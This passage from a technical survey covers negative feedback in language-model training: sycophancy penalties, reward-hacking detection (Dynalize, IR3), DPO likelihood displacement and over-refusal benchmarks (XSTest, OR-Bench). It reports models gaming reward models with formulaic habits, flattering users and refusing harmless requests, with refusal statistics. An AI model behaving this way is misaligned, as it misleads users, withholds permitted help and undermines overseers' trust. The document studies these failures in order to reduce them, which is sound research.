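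The training examples determined what the probe would penalise. When trained only on opinion questions, where agreeing with the user always counted as sycophancy, it learned to penalise any agreement, including agreement with true statements. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions about the tone of film reviews, in which agreeing with a user who was right counted as acceptable. Other examples involved poems that the user liked, and these labelled positive comments as sycophantic and neutral ones as acceptable, whatever the poem's merits. A probe trained on them could learn to penalise praise even when it is deserved.

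Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the penalty's standard deviation across comments on the same poem was on average 0.75 times the reward's. They estimated this from 32 generated comments on each poem in a calibration set. For instance, if the reward has a standard deviation of 2 and the probe score has one of 3, λ is 0.5. The original reward therefore influences the choice of comment more than the penalty does, and the rule works for reward models with different scales.

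The adjusted reward was used to choose among comments written by a fixed language model, OpenChat-3.5, without training a policy. The model wrote up to 32 comments for each test prompt, and the adjusted reward picked one. Choosing from more comments selects more strongly for whatever the reward favours. Each of the 300 test poems came with a user who liked it, a user who disliked it, and a user who gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the comment for each user with an opinion was more positive than the comment for the neutral user. Sycophancy is the difference between how often this happened for users who liked the poem and for users who disliked it. For one RLHF-trained model, Starling-LM, the rates were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 percentage points.

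With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, choosing from more comments widened the gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the adjusted one. Starling-RM, a second reward model, did not have the problem that motivated the penalty. Its original reward already reduced sycophancy as the number of comments grew, and the penalty reduced it further.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a condition that separates the two cases. KL-regularised training multiplies a reply's relative probability by e^(r/β). For the reference model's replies to a user with a false belief, M₁ is the average of this factor over the replies that agree with the user, and M₀ is the average over those that don't. Training increases agreement exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. The size of the increase also depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the initial share of agreeing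 replies, much as in the group of four.

They then derive the smallest correction that stops the increase, which is a penalty on agreement. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest to the one that unpenalised training would produce. For a single prompt, its size follows from the condition above. Subtracting λ from every agreeing reply multiplies M₁ by e^(−λ/β), so the two averages become equal when

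λ = β × log(M₁ / M₀)

Suppose β is 0.5, the correcting replies all score 1, and half of the agreeing replies score 0 while the other half score 2. Both groups average 1, but M₁ is about 27.8 and M₀ is about 7.4, so λ has to be about 0.66. Comparing average scores would not reveal the problem, because training concentrates on the highest-scoring replies in each group.

This derivation assumes a perfect indicator of agreement and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. It also applies the penalty only where the user is wrong. A real detector has to distinguish those cases from ones where the user is right, which the film reviews were meant to teach the probe to do.

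Papadatos and Freedman did not study whether the penalty makes comments worse in other ways, leaving that for later work. Their measure can't detect such harm, because a system that gives every poet the same cold comment has a gap of zero. Selecting from 32 finished comments is also a mild test, since the language model can't adapt to the probe.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports experiments on both points in a different setting. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write code and subtracted λ times a probe's output from the reward of every attempt, with λ set to 2 or 10. Late in training, they recorded how much of the penalty fell on honest solutions that passed the tests, and how many of those solutions had a probe output of at least 0.5. With λ at 10, an output of only 0.1 lowers an honest solution's reward by a full point. If all honest solutions lose about the same amount,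 the penalty cancels out between them, so differences in the penalty matter more than its average. Recording the penalty on honest solutions takes little extra work once the probe is running, and the same check would work for warmth under a penalty on flattery.

### Writing new penalties during training

Sparrow's developers and Papadatos and Freedman had to know in advance what they wanted to suppress. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced Dynalize, which looks for bad habits while the policy is learning them. It works as follows:

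1. Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 groups. It also sees their reward scores, whether each advantage was positive or negative, and the penalties already in force.
2. The proposer looks for flaws in the replies that training is about to reinforce, and describes each flaw so that a judge can recognise it in a single reply. A candidate needs evidence from at least two groups.
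3. A second check discards candidates that duplicate an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the active list, known as the buffer, each time.
4. A smaller language model acts as judge and checks every reply against the whole buffer. Each penalty that applies costs the reply 0.5 points, so a reply with four listed flaws loses 2 points.
5. A penalty leaves the buffer when none of the sampled replies triggers it any more.

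The proposer runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training. The judge adds more computation because it has to read all 512 replies in each of the 200 training steps.

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on counselling replies and short stories, using a 35-billion-parameter policy. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. It is proprietary and the conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat that experiment exactly. The story experiment used a public reward model and public prompts. To detect reward hacking, the researchers also scored the policy on an external benchmark for each task. The counselling benchmark, MindEval, rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6, and the writing benchmark runs from 0 to 100. The reward-model scores in the table are averages from late in training.

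| | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy trained without penalties ended with the higher reward-model score and the lower benchmark score. Dynalize also finished below its own peak, by 0.12 points in counselling and 1.6 in stories, so it slowed the decline but did not fully stop it.

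Developers who track a benchmark can stop training early, so it is fairer to compare Dynalize with the best checkpoint of the unpenalised policy than with the final one. Dynalize's final policy beats that checkpoint by 0.11 points in counselling and 1.6 in stories. These gains are much smaller than the headline difference, although Dynalize's own best checkpoint does better than its final policy.

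Baldo and colleagues report only one training run per setting, so we can't tell how much of a 0.11-point lead is due to chance. They did check another weakness, that the same language model served as both proposer and benchmark judge. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and also scored Dynalize higher late in training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 for the original judge. The *hacktrace* experiments used up to 16 random seeds per setting, which suggests how many runs a firmer comparison would need.

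### Which habits disappeared

The proposer found 20 penalties for counselling, including ones for asking several questions at once and for telling patients what they had realised before they had said so. The judge applied the full list to the unpenalised policy at the end of training and found at least one of these habits in over 90% of replies, and more than four in the average reply. With Dynalize, the average was below two. Some rarer habits vanished within a few steps and their penalties left the buffer. The most common ones became much less frequent but persisted at low rates until the end.

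The size of the penalty is one possible explanation for this persistence, although the researchers did not test it. A habit that raises a reply's reward model score by more than half a point still produces a net gain after the penalty. Both tasks used the same λ of 0.5 even though their reward models have very different scales, so the penalty may have been large relative to the scores in one task and small in the other. Checking this would require the spread of scores within a group, which the averages in the table don't show.

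Dynalize can act only on habits that have already appeared. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew the same way until the proposer wrote a penalty that explicitly covered such openings. In the story task, the unpenalised policy put the word "galactic" into almost every story by the end, whatever the prompt.

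Occasionally starting a reply with "Okay" does no harm. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they target behaviours that become a problem when repeated. However, the judge scores one reply at a time, so it can't measure repetition across conversations. It gives every "Okay" the same penalty, so nothing in the penalty stops the reduction at a reasonable frequency.

The counselling list also shows how separate penalties can add up on one kind of reply. Five of the 20 items concern explaining too much, such as why a breathing exercise works or how sleep affects mood, even though they had passed a check for duplicates. While all five are active, a single explanation that triggers them all loses 2.5 points. Some explanation is part of good counselling, so penalising padding here could suppress useful explanations.

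The MindEval results are somewhat reassuring here. MindEval rates five aspects of counselling separately, and late in training Dynalize scored higher than the unpenalised policy on all of them. Most of the difference came from how natural and unformulaic the replies were, with scores of 3.66 and 2.52. On the relationship with the patient, the aspect closest to warmth, the scores were 3.79 and 3.51. The unpenalised policy had reached 3.76 on that aspect at its best checkpoint, so the penalties seem to have preserved warmth without adding to it. MindEval has no separate rating for useful explanations.

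The same pattern appeared in a further counselling experiment, where the policy held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. The reward model's input included the earlier replies when it scored a later one, so the repetition was now visible to it. Training without penalties still raised the reward-model score while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Dynalize kept the benchmark score high and found several of the same penalties as before.

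### Teaching the reward model the same lessons

In the counselling task, Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model itself, using the list of exploited habits and examples of each. If the repair worked, the policy could train without a judge. They made new preference pairs in which the preferred reply triggered no penalty and had scored in the old reward model's top quarter. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

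The new reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. In a policy trained on this model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. Running Dynalize with the new reward model gave better results than using that model alone, and the proposer found 15 penalties.

These habits overlapped with the original 20 more than the researchers suggest when they call them mostly different. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists under the same name, and both include restating the patient's words before a question, offering a menu of options, and explaining the clinical rationale at length. The corrective pairs therefore seem to have left some old habits rewarded and encouraged new ones, such as closing a conversation with a single word like "Night." Many of the original penalties had targeted padding, so the extra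 pairs may have taught the reward model that shorter is better.

The way the pairs were built could account for some of this. They came from ordinary training replies, which differ in many features besides the penalised habit. Choosing preferred replies that the old reward model scored highly also carries its remaining biases into the new data. This repair failed, but the experiment did not use pairs that differ mainly in one feature, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, so a more careful repair might still work.

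### Splitting a learned reward into clean and hacking parts

Dynalize describes bad habits in words and has a judge look for them. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for them among the internal features of a reward function and subtracts only the reward those features contribute. The method repairs a policy after training, using replies from that policy and from the model it started as. It doesn't need the original reward model.

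The first step is to reconstruct a reward that would explain what training changed. A new network receives one reply from the trained policy and four from the starting model, and learns to score the trained policy's reply highest. As a result, anything that training made more common tends to raise the score. In tests where the real reward model was known, its scores and the new network's scores had rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89.

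Next, a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, breaks the score into parts. The reconstructed reward ends in a linear layer, so each feature adds or removes a definite number of points. The researchers compare these contributions on a small set of known hacked replies (roughly 100 to 500) with the usual contributions. A feature counts as a hacking feature if it raises the score of hacked replies and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. This gives a split:

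reconstructed reward = clean part + hacking part

For a policy that was too cautious, the method found 19 hacking features, which covered stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Beigi and colleagues then compared four ways of using the split:

- **Clean reward only.** The policy trains on the clean part. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, this subtracts the hacking part with λ equal to 1, so the hacking features earn nothing.
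- **Extra charge.** The training reward is the clean part minus η times the hacking part, which is the same as setting λ to 1 + η. Using a hacking feature now costs points.
- **Cap.** The policy maximises the clean part while the average hacking part stays below a ceiling, usually 10% to 20% of its original level. The penalty weight rises when the policy exceeds the ceiling and falls when it doesn't.
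- **Selected replies.** The policy writes 16 replies to each prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning imitates the one with the best reward after the extra charge, provided its hacking part is small. This avoids reinforcement learning.

The table gives the results for two of the problems studied. The gap is how far the proxy reward exceeds the true reward, in an experiment where the true reward is known. The refusal rates come from the experiment on excessive caution.

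| Method | Gap between proxy and true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% | none |
| Plain length penalty | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% | not given |
| Clean reward only | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% | 20–50 |
| Extra charge | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% | 20–50 |
| Cap | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% | 20–50 |
| Selected replies | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% | 5–10 |

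The refusal columns come closer to testing locality than anything in the Sparrow or sycophancy experiments. Refusing a harmful request is similar to refusing a harmless one, so a crude penalty on refusals would probably reduce both. Here the extra penalty cut refusals of harmless requests by about two thirds, while refusals of harmful requests remained at least as common as before. The plain length penalty, though aimed at wordiness, also reduced refusals of harmless requests.

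Some of the paper's other claims are less well supported. Beigi and colleagues say that the corrected models stay within 3% of the original's capabilities. But the knowledge and mathematics scores they report are for policies trained on the reconstructed reward before any correction, so they don't show how the corrections affect capabilities. They also rank imitation of selected replies last among the methods, without mentioning that it had the highest win rate in the experiment on length bias, 71.8% against 68.5% for the cap. The comparison of methods has no error bars, so the small differences between the extra penalty and the cap are hard to interpret.

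The method also needs labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to remove. Someone has to notice that a policy refuses or writes too much, and collect a few hundred cases before the features can be identified. Dynalize's proposer can find a habit nobody had named, but its judge then has to recognise that habit from a description of a sentence or two.

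## What does negative feedback do when the policy is trained on preferences directly?

Sparrow, Dynalize and IR3 compute a reward outside the policy and then train the policy on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so a rejection lowers a response's probability instead of its score. A reward model's scores can all fall at once, but probabilities must sum to one, so the probability that the rejected response loses goes to other responses, and the label doesn't specify which ones.

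### The reward inside the policy

Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy under the KL term, where probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β), and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, depends only on the prompt and so cancels within a pair. The first term is the implicit reward, written r̂, which equals KTO's implicit reward multiplied by β. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely than they were under the reference model, and negative for those it has made less likely. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

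DPO loss = −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected))

A gradient step with step size η then moves the policy's weights by

η × β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(preferred)) × (∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected))

The first gradient in the last bracket raises the probability of the preferred response, and the second, with its minus sign, lowers that of the rejected one. Both have the same weight, which starts at 0.5 because the policy and the reference model are then identical. The weight shrinks as the implicit rewards move apart, but slowly. With β at 0.1, it reaches 0.1 only after the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of about 3.5 billion. (For two responses of 200 tokens, that takes an average relative shift of about 12% per token.)

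As with a reward model, the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it falls if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the preferred responses in a dataset lose log-probability on average while the loss falls. Several groups had already observed this.

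Preferred responses can become more likely under DPO, as they did in some of the experiments by Razin and colleagues. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a gentler push on rejected responses, recounts an argument that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely, because the average of log(π/π_ref) over everything the reference model might write equals minus a KL divergence and so can't be positive. But preferred responses are only a selection of what the reference model might write, so they can become more likely even when the average falls.

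### A penalty on one of three responses

Suppose a policy chooses among responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It computes these from three numbers called logits using the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^(logit). One step of gradient descent on log p(C) with a step size of 1 lowers C's logit by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and raises the logits of A and B by their own probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3.

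| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One step against C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Three steps against C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| One step against A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

B lost probability although nobody penalised it. If A and B had split the probability C lost in proportion to their own probabilities, B would have risen to 0.32. Instead, the step raised A's logit by twice as much as B's, which widened A's lead over B.

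For a small step against response k, another response j loses probability when

p(j) + p(k) < sum of all the squared probabilities

In the example, the sum of squares is 0.46, while the probabilities of B and C add up to only 0.40. The sum of squares can never exceed the largest probability, so a small step against the most likely response raises the probability of every other response. A small step against a very unlikely response raises only those with a probability above the sum of squares, which often means only the most likely one.

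Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired responses less likely. Their analysis breaks a training step on prompt x into parts and follows its effect on another prompt x′, in a formula that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) has since applied to over-refusal:

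change in log π(· | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′,x) × G(x,y)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits for the training example. K measures how strongly that gradient affects the logits for x′ through the network's shared weights, and A accounts for the softmax, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

The carry-over between examples matters because a single DPO pair with freely moving logits can't cause displacement. If B is preferred and C rejected, the two pushes add up to +1 for B's logit, −1 for C's and nothing for A's, and B's probability rises to 0.56. But a language model chooses one token at a time, so once the two responses diverge, each later token choice gets only one of the two pushes. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so updates on one example carry over to others.

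*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends Ren and Sutherland's work, identifies three forces on the probability of a preferred response during DPO. The response's own gradient raises it strongly. The gradient on the paired rejected response lowers it, usually by less. The rejected responses to all the other prompts also lower it, each only slightly, but a dataset contains thousands of them. This third force grows during training because the squeezing effect strengthens as the rejected responses become less likely.

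The experiments in the thesis fit this account. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, switching to DPO lowered the probability the model gave to most responses much faster than continued fine-tuning at the same learning rate would have. Even responses unrelated to the training pairs lost probability. The probability of a sequence built from the model's most likely next token at each position kept rising, though such a sequence need not be a sensible sentence. In the printed examples of degenerate output, a model repeats the same thanks or worried question over and over.

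The thesis proposes fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so pushing them down during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, a model fine-tuned this way won only about 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on preferred responses alone. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. Fine-tuning on slightly worse answers is probably harmless, but if the rejected responses contain dangerous content, the thesis suggests fine-tuning on a range of acceptable alternatives instead.

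### When the preferred response resembles the rejected one

Razin and colleagues found displacement even when they trained on one prompt at a time, so no other examples could have caused it. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were single tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. The researchers call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as another spelling of the same word, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

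They explain these results by the geometry of the network. A language model computes a token's logit as the dot product of a vector for that token and a hidden state for the context. Training on the pair moves the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first entry of each vector measures negation and the second plainness:

- No = (1, 1)
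- Never = (2, 0)
- Yes = (−1, 1)

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, 1). "Never" is the more strongly negative word, so this difference points away from negation. A unit step along it leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30. The logit gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss requires, but both words have lost probability to "Yes".

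Features shared by both responses in a pair cancel out. This protected warmth in the reward model, but in DPO it leaves the shared features without support, while the remaining difference may make some third response more likely. Pairs that differ in only one feature could therefore be good training data for a reward model but risky for DPO. The experiments on displacement did not use pairs built this way, so the size of the risk is unknown.

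For responses of many tokens, the theory leads to a score that developers can compute before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = H(preferred) · H(rejected) − H(preferred) · H(preferred)

The CHES score can also be written as −H(preferred) · (H(preferred) − H(rejected)), where H is the sum of the model's hidden representations over a response's tokens. A high CHES score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. Apart from the minus sign and the sums over tokens, the same expression determines how a training pair changes the preferred response's score in a reward model with a scoring layer.

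To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a higher CHES score always meant a larger drop in the probability of the preferred responses, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Similarity of wording, which earlier work had suspected as a cause, didn't predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a long rejected response, because the hidden representations of different responses tend to point in similar directions and more tokens add more overlap. Filtering by the raw score would therefore favour long preferred responses, so the researchers normalised the score by length when they used it to select data.

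### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement matters little if the probability goes to other good responses, and DPO's success on general benchmarks suggests that it often does. Razin and colleagues therefore looked for a case where the probability would go to clearly bad responses. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each model write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. They used a judge model to label refusals as preferred. When both responses were refusals or neither was, they used a reward model to select the preferred one.

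| Model | Refused before DPO | Refused after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These are rates on the training prompts, and the rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. No competing goal can explain the decline, since the only purpose of the training was to increase refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, though, both responses were refusals, so training penalised one refusal while favouring another. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that the preferences of the tie-breaking reward model weren't responsible.

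The pairs with two refusals and those with two compliant responses both tended to have high CHES scores, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate. The researchers then ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rate fell again.

Filtering worked here by discarding at least 85% of the data, most of which contained no comparison between refusing and complying. Developers could have excluded many of those pairs by checking the labels. CHES is more useful where responses don't fall into such categories, for example when a warm reply is preferred to a slightly more flattering one. A higher refusal rate on unsafe requests doesn't show whether the model now refuses harmless ones.

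### Limiting the push against a response

The bluntest negative feedback has no preferred response at all. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on examples that the model should no longer produce, by minimising

gradient ascent loss = log π(y|x)

Developers use it for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data. The loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability can keep falling as the probability approaches zero. The downward push also grows as the response becomes less likely. In the three-response example, the push on C's logit grows from 0.90 in the first step to 0.97 in the second and 0.99 in the third.

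Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried to make a seven-billion-parameter chat model forget some of the biographies it had learned from TOFU, a benchmark with biographies of 200 invented authors. Gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's general abilities and left it writing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. When the model had to forget 1% of the biographies, forgetting was best after only six gradient steps and then got sharply worse. The best stopping point varied between tasks without a clear pattern, so it is difficult to stop in time.

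Their replacement, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss with the preferred response left out:

NPO loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2 × π(y|x)^β / (π(y|x)^β + π_ref(y|x)^β)

The weight W is 1 at the start, when π equals π_ref, and approaches 0 as the response becomes unlikely. With β set to 1, it falls to 0.18 when the response is a tenth as likely as it was at the start. With β at 0.1, it doesn't fall that far until the response is ten billion times less likely. As β approaches 0, NPO reduces to gradient ascent. KTO's push also fades when the policy strongly favours a bad response, but NPO's doesn't, because W rises towards 2.

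Three steps of NPO with β set to 1 take the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.78, 0.21 and 0.009, compared with 0.89, 0.11 and 0.001 under gradient ascent. B still loses probability, but more slowly, because the weight changes the size of each update and not where the probability goes. This agrees with the paper's theory for a simple logistic model with nearly unrelated examples, in which the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO.

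On TOFU, NPO alone wasn't enough for the harder tasks. With 10% of the invented authors to forget, only NPO combined with ordinary training on data to keep forgot them convincingly while largely preserving general ability. Giving that ordinary training more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the facts. A developer who used NPO against flattery would need similar data to keep, including warm replies. Forgetting a biography is easier than removing flattery, however, because the facts about one invented author have little to do with the rest of what the model knows.

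DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, is one of several changes to the DPO loss that directly support the preferred response. The simplest of these changes adds −α × log π(preferred) to the loss, where α sets the strength. This term rises whenever the preferred response becomes less likely, so widening the gap between the two responses no longer guarantees a lower loss. Razin and colleagues show that support of this kind counteracts displacement in theory, and in their refusal experiment the simplest version prevented the drop. Filtering by CHES raised the refusal rate further, perhaps because supporting one refusal doesn't remove the push against another.

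### Training on mistakes alone

Training only on negative gradients should be the worst option if all they do is damage a model. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way on mathematics problems in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers, giving +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. One version of the policy learned only from its correct solutions and another only from its incorrect ones. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts.

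| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalising mistakes improved single attempts on the MATH test nearly as much as GRPO did, without reducing the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. Only rewarding correct solutions made the model repeat solutions it had already found and lose others. The AIME results are less certain, because that exam has 30 problems and the lead over GRPO at 256 attempts is a single problem.

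Zhu and colleagues explain the gains with a gradient much like the one in the three-response example. Penalising a token raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so the policy moves towards alternatives that were already likely. The same mechanism produces the squeezing effect. The results differ partly because of which responses were already likely. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math solved 63% of the MATH problems at the first attempt, so probability taken from a wrong solution had a good chance of moving to a right one. In the refusal experiment, the probability often moved to a harmful answer.

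The effect of penalties also depends on where the penalised responses come from. The policy in the mathematics experiment wrote its own solutions throughout training, so a response with a probability of 0.1 received a penalty in only about a tenth of the samples. Scaled down by that factor, a step against C lowers B only from 0.300 to 0.298. Most penalties fall on mistakes the policy makes often, and a step against a common response spreads probability out, as the step against A did. Consistent with this, the policy trained only on mistakes kept almost all of its original variety. DPO on a fixed dataset keeps penalising the same responses after the policy has stopped producing them. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, likewise traces squeezing to "easy negatives", responses from which the policy has little left to learn.

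Sampling from the policy isn't a complete safeguard. The responses in the refusal experiment also came from the models, although the researchers collected them once, before training. The labels also differed in meaning, because the checking program penalised only wrong solutions, whereas one refusal in each pair was always labelled the loser, even if both were acceptable.

Penalties alone eventually failed in mathematics too. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps, but not when they added correct solutions at a tenth of the weight. Nearly all their evidence comes from Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size, and from tasks with a clear right answer. There is no such answer to check flattery against, and if a policy has learned to flatter, its next most likely response may also be flattery.

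*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) examines which mistakes are most useful for training. Its method trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then uses those solutions to improve the main model. It also cites earlier findings that near misses give a much stronger signal than random errors. This fits the analysis of easy negatives, but a near miss may also closely resemble the correct solution, and such resemblance caused displacement in DPO.

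*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes that problem in GRPO, where the policy generates new responses throughout training. The probability of some correct solutions barely rose or even fell, because penalizing certain tokens in incorrect solutions also made the correct ones less likely. The proposed remedy estimates each token's influence on the correct solutions and weakens the penalty only on the harmful tokens. It substantially reduced the problem, and the resulting models did better at mathematics than several baselines.

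## Do penalties spread to acceptable behaviours that resemble the target?

Effects similar to the spillover from wrong solutions to correct ones also occur outside mathematics. Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones that use the same words, and language models steered away from toxic text get worse at handling text by and about minority groups. However, most of this evidence comes from trained policies and other text generators, not reward models, and only some of it shows that a negative signal caused the harm.

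### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some contain a word that also has a dangerous meaning, as in asking where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game or private details of a fictional character. The researchers also made 200 unsafe counterparts through small edits. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a running program) became one about killing a person. A model that refuses everything fails the safe questions, even though it passes the unsafe ones.

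They read every response and separated full refusals from partial ones. A partial refusal might warn the user against killing time at the airport, then suggest ways to pass the time. They tested two of the models with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) telling the model to be safe.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
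|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, with system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, without | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, with system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, without | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words such as "kill" instead of the meaning of the whole question. If "kill" appeared almost only in dangerous requests during training, the model would learn to refuse harmless requests that share the word. But Meta hasn't published Llama 2's training data, so the researchers couldn't check this.

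Refusals also depend on the system prompt, not only on training. In the table, removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals of safe questions from 38% to 14% without any change to its weights. Some refusals may be deliberate. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, and Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer might tolerate this to protect real people's privacy.

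Newer models soon outgrew the test. According to Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, Llama-3-70B answers nearly all of the 250 safe questions properly. They built a larger and harder benchmark in three steps:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, writes 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
2. The same model rewrites each one as five requests that should be harmless but still sound alarming. A question about killing someone might become a request for help with a realistic prop knife for a play.
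3. Three other language models judge each rewritten request, and it enters the benchmark if a majority considers it safe.

This produced 80,000 harmless requests. Cui and colleagues added 600 harmful ones to detect models that answer everything. They also selected a hard set of about 1,000 harmless requests that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. The table shows how often some of the 32 models they tested refused requests in this set.

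| Model family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4% (March 2023) | 12.7% (January 2024) |
| Llama 70B | 96.0% (Llama 2) | 3.0% (Llama 3.1) |
| Claude | 91.0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 43.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Gemini Pro | 9.7% (1.0) | 88.0% (1.5) |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates describe systems from 2023 and 2024, not current ones. The rates were also high partly because the hard set consists of requests that models had already refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set, compared with 73% of the full benchmark.

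Mistakes by the three judges may inflate the rates further. In a check against expert labels, the judges passed 16% of harmful requests as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten requests were still harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of the accepted ones would be harmful, or about 1,450 in a set of 80,000. Models are right to refuse these, so a hard set built from refused requests could contain a much higher share of them.

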